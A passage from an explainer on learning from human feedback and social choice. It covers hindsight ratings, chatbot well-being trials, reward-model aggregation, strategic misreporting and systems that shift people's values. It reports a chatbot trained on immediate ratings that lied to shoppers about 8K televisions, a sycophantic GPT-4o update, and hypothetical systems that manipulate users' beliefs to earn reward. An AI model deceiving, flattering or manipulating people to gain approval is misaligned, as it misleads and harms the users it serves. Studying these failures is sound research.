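One remedy is to collect ratings after people know how things turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, using another language model to play the customers and rate the chatbots. In one version, this model rated the chatbot right after the conversation. In the other, it first received a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

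The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to mislead people. When a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, it said that two of the three on offer had 8K, although none did. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that none did. Immediate ratings depend on what customers expect, and a chatbot can raise their expectations by lying, but its lies don't affect the simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even when the simulation is inaccurate, because the chatbot gains nothing by distorting it.

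They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Each person got a shopping requirement, consulted a chatbot, decided whether to buy something and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return what they had bought, which served as a measure of regret. People who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and people who bought something unsuitable got −1. For a suitable purchase, the utility was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $500 when $400 was enough got 0.8.

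| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. The study measured the outcome and people's approval before and after it, but not their well-being. It also had a ground truth, because the experimenters told people what they needed. Nobody can tell that to someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner, and a person who leaves won't find out how staying would have gone. A system could also get good ratings in hindsight by changing what its users want.

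### Trials of chatbots and well-being

Some researchers have asked people how they are doing after they use a chatbot, which gives evidence about later well-being rather than approval. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Some of them talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, and 75 per cent of this group later reported following its advice. According to a published summary of the paper, these conversations had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual ones. The result suggests that people's willingness to take advice is a poor sign that it helps them, though the casual conversations may have helped people too.

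*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games. Over three weeks, it found no significant effect on loneliness or social health, both self-reported. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 after one week and 1.94 against 1.49 after two. That could be a good sign if the chatbot made them keener on company, or a bad one if it made them feel the lack of it.

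Another randomised study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), measured how lonely people felt and, separately, how isolated they were. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely while they saw less and less of their friends. That person's life might be going better on the momentary-feeling account, but it would be worse in one respect on a list that included friendship.

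*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to artificial characters, for about a year. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, because people had less contact with other humans. The study measured outcomes over a much longer period than three weeks, but it didn't assign people to use the service at random, so people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to the characters for company. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The analysis tried to correct for this, but the people who dropped out may have differed in ways it missed.

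Personalised systems might do better, since they could learn what matters to each user. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 992 people to discuss relationships for five days with a model that remembered their earlier conversations, one that had a profile of them from a survey, or one that had neither. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it was personalised. Akbulut and colleagues measured attitudes, disclosure and reliance on the model, but not whether people's relationships improved. They describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues in which personalisation made people more likely to see the AI as a friend but had no effect on their social and emotional health.

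Taken together, the randomised trials give little reason to think that ordinary chatbot use makes people's lives much better or much worse within a few weeks. They don't test a system trained to improve well-being.

### Benchmarks and developers' promises

Developers can test before release whether a model's answers would be good for people. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores models on seven dimensions, including health, close relationships, financial stability, and faith and spirituality. It treats a score of 90 as a sign of strong alignment, and no model reached 90 on all seven. Requiring a high score on every dimension avoids having to decide how to weigh health against friendship. But it also means a model can fail because of a low score on any one dimension, including faith, which many people wouldn't put on the list.

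*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses a simulated user who talks to the model over several turns and adapts to its replies. This can expose problems that build up during a conversation, such as a model agreeing with the user a little more each time. The paper acknowledges that no single, definitive list of human outcomes is possible. Both benchmarks judge how a model behaves, and a simulated user has no life that could improve, so a good score doesn't show that users approved or felt better.

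After withdrawing the GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even when users seemed to like the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality can suit them all. These promises should make it harder to release another sycophantic model. But a model can pass a test for sycophancy without doing its users any good, and only follow-up over time would show whether it had helped them.

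Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to go further and offer at least one version of their models trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. They admit this would be hard. Suppose Eve has 300 conversations with an assistant in a year and her life satisfaction rises from 6 to 7. The rise may be due to a single reply, to all of them or to a new friend she never mentioned to the assistant, so the developers wouldn't know which replies to reward. Ratings at the end of each conversation are more plentiful than measures of life satisfaction, and training tends to follow whatever feedback is plentiful.

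They suggest letting users choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. A coach would have to explain its objections, and the user could always overrule it. This lets people who disagree about well-being pursue it in their own ways. Adam could tell his coach that he wants to finish the novel, and it could judge its advice by his progress without knowing which account of well-being is correct. If he got discouraged after three chapters and asked for a new game, the coach would have to guess whether he had changed his mind or was about to do something he would regret. It could tell him what it suspected and recommend a game if he still wanted one.

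## What happens when people disagree

A coach can follow Adam's own idea of a good life because its advice mostly affects Adam. Other decisions have to be the same for everyone. Suppose a village of 100 people has money for either new park benches or an evening bus. Sixty villagers mildly prefer the benches, and forty strongly prefer the bus. The villagers ask an AI system to recommend one.

### Four kinds of disagreement

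The villagers may disagree about facts, such as how many people would ride the bus. Every approach can handle this, because the village can run the bus for a month and count the passengers. But a system that learns from people's preferences should first find out what they believe. Someone who opposes the bus only because they expect it to be noisy may change their mind if they hear that it is quiet.

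People may also disagree about how much each person's stake counts, for example whether a pensioner's evening out matters more than a walker's rest. Narens and Skyrms designed accommodation for this kind of disagreement. Multiplying people's happiness together avoids it. If the village always votes on how to spend its money, that norm can also settle the disagreement.

Some disagreements are about what well-being is. One villager may think the bus is worth having only if people enjoy their evenings more, while another thinks independence is good for people whether they enjoy it or not. Accommodation can take both views into account, because a person's utility function can reflect anything they care about. Multiplying hedonic values counts only how pleasant people's time is, so it can't take both into account, and the second villager would say it leaves out the main benefit of the bus.

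The last kind of disagreement is about who has a say. People in the next village would ride the bus too, and children not yet born would use the benches, but none of the approaches settles whether they count. Accommodation starts once people have joined the conversation, a sum or a product requires a list of people to include, and a system that learns norms requires a choice of whose disapproval matters.

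### Sixty people against forty

Suppose each of the sixty would gain 1 from getting the benches instead of the bus, and each of the forty would gain 3 from getting the bus instead.

| Rule | Benches | Bus | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count votes | 60 | 40 | Benches |
| Add up the gains | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 3 = 120 | Bus |
| Rescale everyone's gain to 1, then add | 60 × 1 = 60 | 40 × 1 = 40 | Benches |

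The second and third rules both add up gains and differ only in the unit they use for each person. The forty will object that rescaling ignores how much more they care. But their "3" doesn't show that they care more unless their units are the same size as everyone else's, and whether they are is the point in dispute.

The villagers don't have to agree on an exact rate. If one unit for a supporter of the bus counts as r units for a supporter of the benches, the bus wins when 120r is more than 60, or when r is above ½. People who think r is 0.7 and people who think it is 2 can both accept the bus.

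Multiplying people's happiness makes the units irrelevant, but the result then depends on how happy people already are. If everyone's happiness would be 10 without their preferred option, the benches multiply the product by 1.1 sixty times, a factor of about 300, and the bus multiplies it by 1.3 forty times, a factor of about 36,000, so the bus wins. If the forty would be at 50 without the bus, the bus multiplies the product by 1.06 forty times, a factor of about 10, and the benches win.

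### What a reward model does with disagreement

Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons have already chosen a way to settle disagreements among those people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual method treats the people comparing replies as interchangeable, and treats conflicts between them as noise around a common ground truth. If sixty people prefer one reply and forty prefer the other, the model fits the data as if one person slightly preferred the first.

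*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't among the model's inputs, such as who is judging. Its example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 20, the average user gains 3.2. The chatbot will still learn to leave the grant out, because most comparisons favour answers that don't mention it.

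A reward model trained on pooled comparisons provably ranks replies by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is its average chance of winning a comparison with another reply. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each reply any score. Training adjusts the scores until the average win rate they predict for each reply matches the one in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the replies in the same order as their actual win rates.

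The Borda count also involves a choice of unit. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a reply's Borda count equals its average position in people's rankings, where the bottom of each ranking is 0 and the top is 1. Everyone therefore gets the same scale, and the strength of a person's preferences affects the count only through the order in which they rank the replies.

So the Borda count's ranking of two options, like the equal-range rule's, can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the village adds a third option, the same bus painted an ugly colour, and everyone slightly prefers the ordinary bus to the ugly one. If people choose without error, the benches win 60 per cent of their comparisons with either bus. The ordinary bus wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the benches and all its comparisons with the ugly bus, for an average of 70 per cent. The reward model now ranks the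 ordinary bus first, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that such near-copies are common when a language model generates the replies, since it often phrases one answer in several ways.

Some developers keep only the majority's verdict on each pair. Halpern and colleagues note that this amounts to a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks replies by how many others they beat. The benches beat both buses by 60 to 40, so they come first again. A step that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore change which group's preference wins.

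Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that divide them. This can be a sensible way to live with disagreement, but critics think it rewards bland replies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that it can also leave out rare but important preferences, like those of the students who needed the grant.

### What comparisons can't reveal

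More comparisons of this kind wouldn't solve the problem. If the forty gained 1.2 from the bus instead of 3, they would make the same choices, but their total gain would be 48, less than the 60 from the benches. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when people choose without error, no method can always tell from pooled comparisons which option has the highest average utility.

They also propose detecting disagreement by having the model learn a range of scores for each reply. They tested this on data in which some people had judged how helpful replies were and others how harmless. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers. A model that judged each reply by the low end of its range did so for 13 per cent, and was almost as good at recognising helpful replies to ordinary prompts.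 Using the low end is useful when low scores are warnings about harm, but it also settles disagreements in a way that gives a lot of power to whoever objects most.

Mistakes can help, as they did with Ann's soup. Suppose the villagers follow the noisy-choice model with a β of 1. The sixty pick the benches 73 per cent of the time, and the forty pick the bus 95 per cent of the time. The benches then win about 46 per cent of comparisons, so the reward model scores the bus higher. If β is 3, the sixty pick the benches 95 per cent of the time and the forty almost always pick the bus. The benches then win 57 per cent of comparisons and score higher, although the gains haven't changed.

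Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much this can reduce average utility. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a system could achieve to the average utility it does achieve. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the average utility that was possible.

Their main example needs many possible replies. Suppose 20 per cent of users get a utility of 1 from one special reply and 0 from every other reply. The remaining 80 per cent get 0 from the special reply and 0.1 from every other. If β is 5, the minority picks the special reply over any other 99 per cent of the time, and the majority picks it 38 per cent of the time. The special reply therefore wins about 50 per cent of its comparisons (0.2 × 99 + 0.8 × 38). Any two of the other replies also tie, because each user values them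 equally. A learner with one comparison from each user can't distinguish the special reply from the rest, although its average utility is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mix of replies that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons. The usual reward-model method does worse, though its distortion is at most the square of this figure, or about 6.4. That ceiling disappears when the system has to stay close to the model it started from, as it normally does in practice. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β, because the reward model fits the comparisons it sees most often and can get the rare ones backwards.

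These results need a convention about units too. Gölz and colleagues assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) notes that most early work on distortion instead made each voter's utilities add up to one. Without any such assumption, one voter's utility could outweigh everyone else's, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) reports that every non-random voting rule then has unlimited distortion. A conventionalist can accept all these theorems as measures of how badly comparisons serve a standard that people have already agreed on, since the theorems don't show that the standard is true.

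### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous result about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of people, who may rank the options in any order. No rule can always produce a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
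- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

A majority vote on each pair meets all three conditions but may not produce a ranking. If a third of people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Borda count always produces a ranking but breaks the second condition, as it did when the ugly bus changed how the benches compared with the ordinary bus.

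Reward models can also break the first condition. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues about models that score each option by a weighted sum of its features. The standard training method can rank one option above another even when everyone prefers the second, because the weights that best fit the comparisons overall may get that pair wrong.

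So Arrow's theorem rules out an AI system that learns only people's rankings and combines them in a way that meets all his conditions. It doesn't rule out a vote between the benches and the bus, because the village has only two options, or adding up gains at an agreed rate, which uses information about strength that rankings lack. Knowing each person's utilities on their own interval scale wouldn't be enough to avoid the impossibility, because a rule that had to ignore everyone's units and zeros would still face it. Multiplication avoids the impossibility by using a real zero for each person, as long as everyone is happy on balance.

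The theorem is therefore a reason to look for a rate, but it doesn't help people find one. Designers who do without a rate have to give up one of the conditions, and they should at least know which. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes training methods that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can deliberately choose which condition to give up.

### People outside the agreement

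Saarinen gives the example of two people who could rob a bank with little risk of getting caught. They might converge on robbing it because they would both gain, and nothing in the model of accommodation rules this out. They could agree on how to compare their gains and divide the money accordingly, while the bank's customers, who would bear the loss, would take no part in the agreement.

Multiplication has the same gap. If the robbery raises each robber's happiness from 10 to 15, the product rises by a factor of 2.25. If we include 1,000 customers who each lose 0.1 per cent of their happiness, the product falls to about 83 per cent of its original value, and the robbery fails the test. Accommodation could include the customers too, but doesn't have to. A system that had learned society's norms would refuse to help, since people in general disapprove of robbery. This is a good reason to let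 small groups make their own agreements only within the norms of a larger one. But the larger group can also leave people out, as the segregated town did.

Minorities can also take part in an agreement and still have little influence over it. Suppose the sixty villagers who want benches think one unit for a bus supporter counts as only 0.2 of one of theirs, while the forty bus supporters think it counts as 0.9. If the village averages all 100 opinions, the rate is 0.48, just below the ½ that the bus needs. If it gives the two camps equal weight, the rate is 0.55 and the bus wins. The villagers wanted a rate so that they could weigh the strength of people's interests, but the rate itself depends on whether they average across people or across camps.

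Future people can't take part. Suppose the villagers could afford both the benches and the bus by selling their only wood. Everyone now alive might gain, but the people who would have played there in fifty years can't object. The village could appoint someone to speak for those future people, but that person would have to guess their tradeoff constants, and nobody could correct the guess in time. If the sale also affects who will be born, the villagers can't use the product to compare the two futures.

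### Separate conventions for separate communities

Leibo and colleagues propose that people who disagree could adopt different conventions instead of sharing one. The simplest example in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) shows how much this could help. Half of all users value one reply at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest value them the other way around. Using the same mix of the two replies for everyone gives people ½ on average, but a system that knows each user's group can give everyone 1.

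Their method trains one system that treats groups differently and guarantees each group a distortion no worse than the limit for a whole population. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 when Nash learning gave everyone the same mix.

This works well for coffee because each person drinks only their own. But the village can't both build the benches that sixty people want and run the bus that forty want if it has money for only one. Communities also affect one another. Suppose two villages on the same river have each settled how to weigh their own members' interests, and the upper one wants more water for its fields. They also need a rule for dealing with each other, such as equal shares of the river. But the shares could be equal per village or per person, and the larger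 village will prefer equal shares per person.

So communities with separate conventions still need a shared convention about contact between them. This may be easier to reach than a complete rate of exchange, because the villages only have to agree about the river. They also need a way to decide who belongs to which community. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, someone has to specify the groups before training, and the guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of users, the main part of the allowed error is ten times as large as for the whole population. Someone who disagrees with their own community would also need a right to leave it, which the community might not want to grant.

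### Agreeing on values for one kind of situation

People may also disagree less than they seem to. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tested this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three divisive questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters used on 6 January 2021.

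A chatbot based on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If someone began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to. It summarised the answers on a card. One card was about helping the girl make her own choice without pushing an agenda, and another was about helping her find people with more life experience. These two cards seem much easier to combine than the opposing slogans.

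GPT-4 also wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in the story had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. They call the resulting network a moral graph. They found the leading values with PageRank, a method for ranking web pages that gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages.

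The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, which formed only one small loop. The researchers left out about 4 per cent of conflicts because they found no value that both sides considered wiser. When participants saw their own value beside its neighbours in the graph, 89 per cent said its place was fair. As more people took part, the value mentioned most often by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top, although those women had no extra votes.

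This is good evidence that people who disagree about slogans can agree about what a helpful answer should consider. It is weaker evidence that they agree about which values are wiser, because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may have affected the results. A stricter test would show some participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction. Participants also judged the graph rather than the answers of a chatbot trained on it.

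The method is less useful for the village. Klingefjord and colleagues say that it cannot resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose for the other to win, and they suggest using separate models or another method, such as voting. They also relied on further conventions to build the graph, letting a majority decide each arrow and asking only Americans. They acknowledge that the method might not find the same agreement in countries with very different cultures.

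A further convention doesn't always need another to support it. The forty villagers may accept losing a vote because they expect to win others, even if they never agree about how much the bus matters. Disagreement about who has a say is harder to settle by voting, because the villagers would need a list of voters before they could vote on who should be on it. Even if they all agreed that the next village has no say, the people there would have taken no part in that agreement.

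## How people and AI systems can manipulate what is learned

The rate that Adam and Eve agree on depends on the starting constant each of them claims, so either can change it by lying. Suppose that washing up after a dinner party would lower Adam's utility by 7 and Eve's by 5, each on their own scale from 0 to 10. If Adam starts at 1, Eve starts at 3, and Adam covers a third of the gap, they agree on 5/3, as before. Eve's loss is then multiplied by 5/3 and counts as about 8.3, more than Adam's 7, so he washes up.

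If Adam claims to start at 0.4 and they make the same concessions, they meet at about 1.27. Eve's loss now counts as 6.3, so she washes up. Adam could also state his real view and refuse to move. If Eve keeps closing the gap by herself, they end up at his rate of 1, and her loss counts as only 5.

Adam might lie even if he isn't trying to avoid the dishes. If he believes that 1 is the right rate and expects Eve to say 3, he can get 1 by claiming to start at 0. Eve could reason the same way and claim to start at 7, which would bring the rate to 3 if Adam were honest.

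Narens and Skyrms mention that people may move apart strategically, each hoping to exploit the other's good will, and expect this to end in divorce rather than agreement. Their convergence theorem excludes such cases because it assumes that the gap always shrinks. But the gap also shrinks when Adam lies about his starting point, or when Eve does all the moving, so the theorem guarantees agreement in both cases, and the agreed rate doesn't show that one of them cheated.

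Lies are harder to notice in a large group. In the village that had to choose between benches and a bus, the average opinion about the rate was 0.48, below the 0.5 needed to choose the bus. If a single bus supporter had claimed 3 instead of 0.9, the average would have risen to 0.501 and the village would have chosen the bus.

### Rules that make lying pointless

A rule for combining people's reports is strategyproof if nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many familiar rules are not strategyproof. Suppose the village adds a playground to its options and each person votes for one option. Forty-five people vote for the benches, 40 for the bus and 15 for the playground, so the benches win. If the 15 prefer the bus to the benches, they could have made the bus win by 55 votes to 45 by pretending it was their favourite.

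In the 1970s the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem is very hard to avoid. Their theorem covers rules that pick one winner from everyone's rankings of the options without using chance. People may rank the options in any order, and at least three options must be able to win. Under these conditions, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the same person's favourite.

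Relaxing some of these conditions can prevent strategic voting. If there are only two options, a majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. If the rule can use chance, the village can draw one voter's name at random and follow that person's choice, so nobody has a reason to lie.

Another way to avoid this problem is to limit the preferences people can have. If everyone wants the rate to be as close as possible to their own opinion, the village can use the median, the middle opinion when people line up from lowest to highest. Someone above the median can't raise it by claiming an even higher number. But sixty of the 100 villagers put the rate at 0.2, so the median is 0.2 and the forty bus supporters would have no influence on it. The median also doesn't prevent manipulation by people who care more about the result than about the rate.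 A villager with the middle opinion who wanted new benches could report a lower rate than they believed in.

Reward models have a similar problem, even though they score replies instead of picking a winner. Their scores rank all the replies, and *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves a counterpart of Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem for rules that produce a whole ranking. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no such rule is strategyproof if it treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences.

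The Borda count, which reward models follow when they learn from pooled comparisons, is easy to manipulate. With the ugly bus on the village's list, the ordinary bus came first with an average of 70 per cent, against 60 per cent for the benches. If 21 of the 60 people who want benches pretend to prefer the ugly bus to the ordinary one, the ordinary bus's average falls to 59.5 per cent and the benches come first.

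*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than averages like this one, such as rules that always pick an option if it beats each of the others in a majority vote. The benches would win under such a rule without anyone lying. But Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem applies to these rules too, so they can make successful lies rarer but can't rule them out.

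### What honesty costs

People who compare replies for an AI developer may care how the finished system behaves. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that two training methods designed for people with different preferences are not strategyproof, which means that a person can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

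In one of their examples, two people judge replies by two features, say brevity and warmth. The first person cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Reply A scores ½ on both features, while reply B scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both people are honest, the system picks A because its total value to them is 1, compared with ¾ for B. If the first person pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, A appears to be worth nothing to them. A's total then falls to ½, below B's ¾, so the system picks B and the first person gets ¾ instead of ½.

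One person can do a lot of damage by exaggerating a preference. Suppose everyone else mildly prefers replies with a certain feature, and one person pretends to care enormously about something nobody really cares about, such as the number of headings. In the worst case, the system picks a reply full of headings that is worth almost nothing to anyone. People can exaggerate in this way even if they only compare replies, because the noisy-choice model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently someone chooses. To appear to care a great deal about headings, a person only has to pick the reply with more of them every time.

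Kleine Buening and colleagues then use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to work out how much value is lost by preventing this. Suppose ten friends are ordering one pizza to share. Each has a different favourite topping, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and a plain pizza is worth 0.99 to everybody. The plain pizza gives a total of 9.9, but a rule that follows one friend's choice gives about 1. Letting chance decide whom to follow doesn't help, because every friend would pick their own topping. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k people, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total, however much data it has.

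They therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much weight each person gives to each feature, takes the median weight for each, and chooses cautiously to allow for errors in the estimates. If people provide four times as many comparisons, the limit on what anyone can gain by lying halves. The method assumes that the system can adjust each feature separately, for example by making replies warmer without making them longer.

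Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the result approaches the best total utility as more people take part. This holds only if the median opinion is close to the average, which it often isn't. In the college chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant raised average utility but left most students slightly worse off. The median change in utility is therefore negative however many students take part, so a system using the median would not mention the grant.

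*Beyond RLHF and NLHF: Population-Proportional Alignment* (2025) also doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is always a group's best strategy. Its method limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and each group still does best to name its real favourite as its top choice.

Other methods often avoid the conflict between honesty and good results. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, treat each choice between two replies as a separate vote. The more people prefer a reply, the more likely the system is to give it. Nobody can gain by lying, because a false vote can only raise the chance of getting the reply they like less and has no effect on other questions. In the simplest version, the system picks a person at random for each question and gives the reply that person prefers. This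 doesn't require a separate model for each person, because one model can reproduce the lottery's results on average.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that ordinary training on pooled comparisons comes close to this lottery if people choose without error and the training questions match the ones the system will face. In the lottery, a small lie changes the chance of each reply only slightly. If the system instead always gives the reply with the highest score, a small lie can change its answer completely, which is why 21 villagers could manipulate the Borda count so easily.

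The lottery can still be very bad for a minority with strong preferences. Suppose 99 people would gain 1 from an action and one person would lose 1,000. The system would act 99 per cent of the time, for an average total of about −892, whereas doing nothing would give 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss can be an arbitrarily large share of the best possible total. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, the lottery lost only a limited share, but those data included no cases where a few people had very strong preferences against a majority with mild ones. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot replies came out worse than if the system had picked replies at random.

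Both papers measure these losses by adding up utilities, so the results depend on the rate used to compare one person's utility with another's. If the one person's loss counted as 50 instead of 1,000, the decision would give a total gain of 49 and the lottery would nearly always produce the right outcome. So people who disagree about the rate may also disagree about how much is lost by keeping everyone honest.

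### Checking reports against a fact

Lying is easier to discourage when someone can check the reports later. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation company that trains a language model on drivers' reports, such as whether a route was congested between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. Some drivers may exaggerate their confidence to gain influence, as weather forecasters sometimes do when they overstate the chance of rain. But the reports can later be checked against data from road sensors.

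All the drivers start with equal influence, and the company then gives more weight to those who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that under this scheme drivers do best by reporting honestly, even without payments. The company's total loss, compared with always following the most accurate driver, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so 100 times as many rounds cuts the limit on the average loss per round to a tenth. Hao and Duan also prove that using the median does much worse, because it never gives full credit to the most accurate driver.

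No sensor could show whether Eve's constant of 3 was more accurate than Adam's constant of 1. But even if no rate is the true one, there is still a fact about whether 3 is Eve's real opinion. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, payments can encourage people to report their opinions honestly when nobody can observe the truth directly. Paying people when their answers match is one approach, but it encourages honesty only if people expect others to be honest, since they would earn just as much by agreeing on a false answer.

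### Systems that change people's values

Honest reports don't help if an AI system has changed the opinions people report. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a model in which anything a system does can change both the situation and the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another. The designer has to choose which reward function the system should follow.

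In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he gives the first one a reward of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later theory a reward of +100. Suppose being left alone is always worth 0 to him.

A system that maximises Bob's reward at each moment will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have a goal of this kind. They also prove more generally that, when there are two states of mind and no way back from the second, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring about the change if the average reward is higher afterwards. For example, if converting someone lowers reward by 100 once and then raises it by 1 a day, the gains outweigh the loss after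 100 days.

Maximising Bob's final opinion is even worse. The system would turn him into a conspiracy theorist even if it could act only once, because he would then approve of the change. Developers usually train language models in a similar way, since people judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model may therefore learn to win people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering fits this pattern.

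A system that follows only the values Bob has at the start can still manipulate him. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will bring him back if he starts to change his mind. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life if he had it. A system that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

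Averaging over a person's different values gives a result that depends on how those values are scaled. Suppose the system gives equal weight to Bob's opinion before and after his conversion. Showing him a conspiracy theory then scores (−100 + 100)/2 = 0, the same as leaving him alone. If we double the later Bob's numbers, showing him the theory scores 50, so by this measure the system should convert him. The two versions of Bob need a tradeoff constant, as Adam and Eve do, and the system can change what one of them thinks of the tradeoff.

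A system could instead follow the values Bob would have had if the system had never existed. This would protect him from conversion in the example, but those values would be hard to estimate, and people's values don't always develop well on their own. The system also couldn't help Bob improve on those values, and it might still push Derek into poetry.

Planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. It gives a system less time to benefit from changing someone, but can also leave later harm out of account. A system that considers only the next click may show people clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the trust it would lose. Carroll and colleagues also consider a system that acts only if the person would prefer the action to inaction in every state of mind they could reach. Such a system could never show Bob a conspiracy theory, but in many other cases it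 could hardly do anything.

All these objectives have trouble because some influence is good. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories. He hates the first lesson, but it gives him a taste for the piano and he loves the rest. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy theory case, yet many people would think the system had done him a favour. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical description of a case sometimes can't show which values a system should follow.

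### How influence could change an agreement

Suppose Adam and Eve have an assistant that earns a reward whenever they accept its proposals. It could listen to them and look for a compromise, but it might also learn to persuade Eve that she fusses too much about housework. If her constant fell from 3 to 1, she and Adam would agree at once, and she would wash up after the dinner party. A system rewarded only for agreement would have an incentive to change the mind of whichever of them was easier to persuade.

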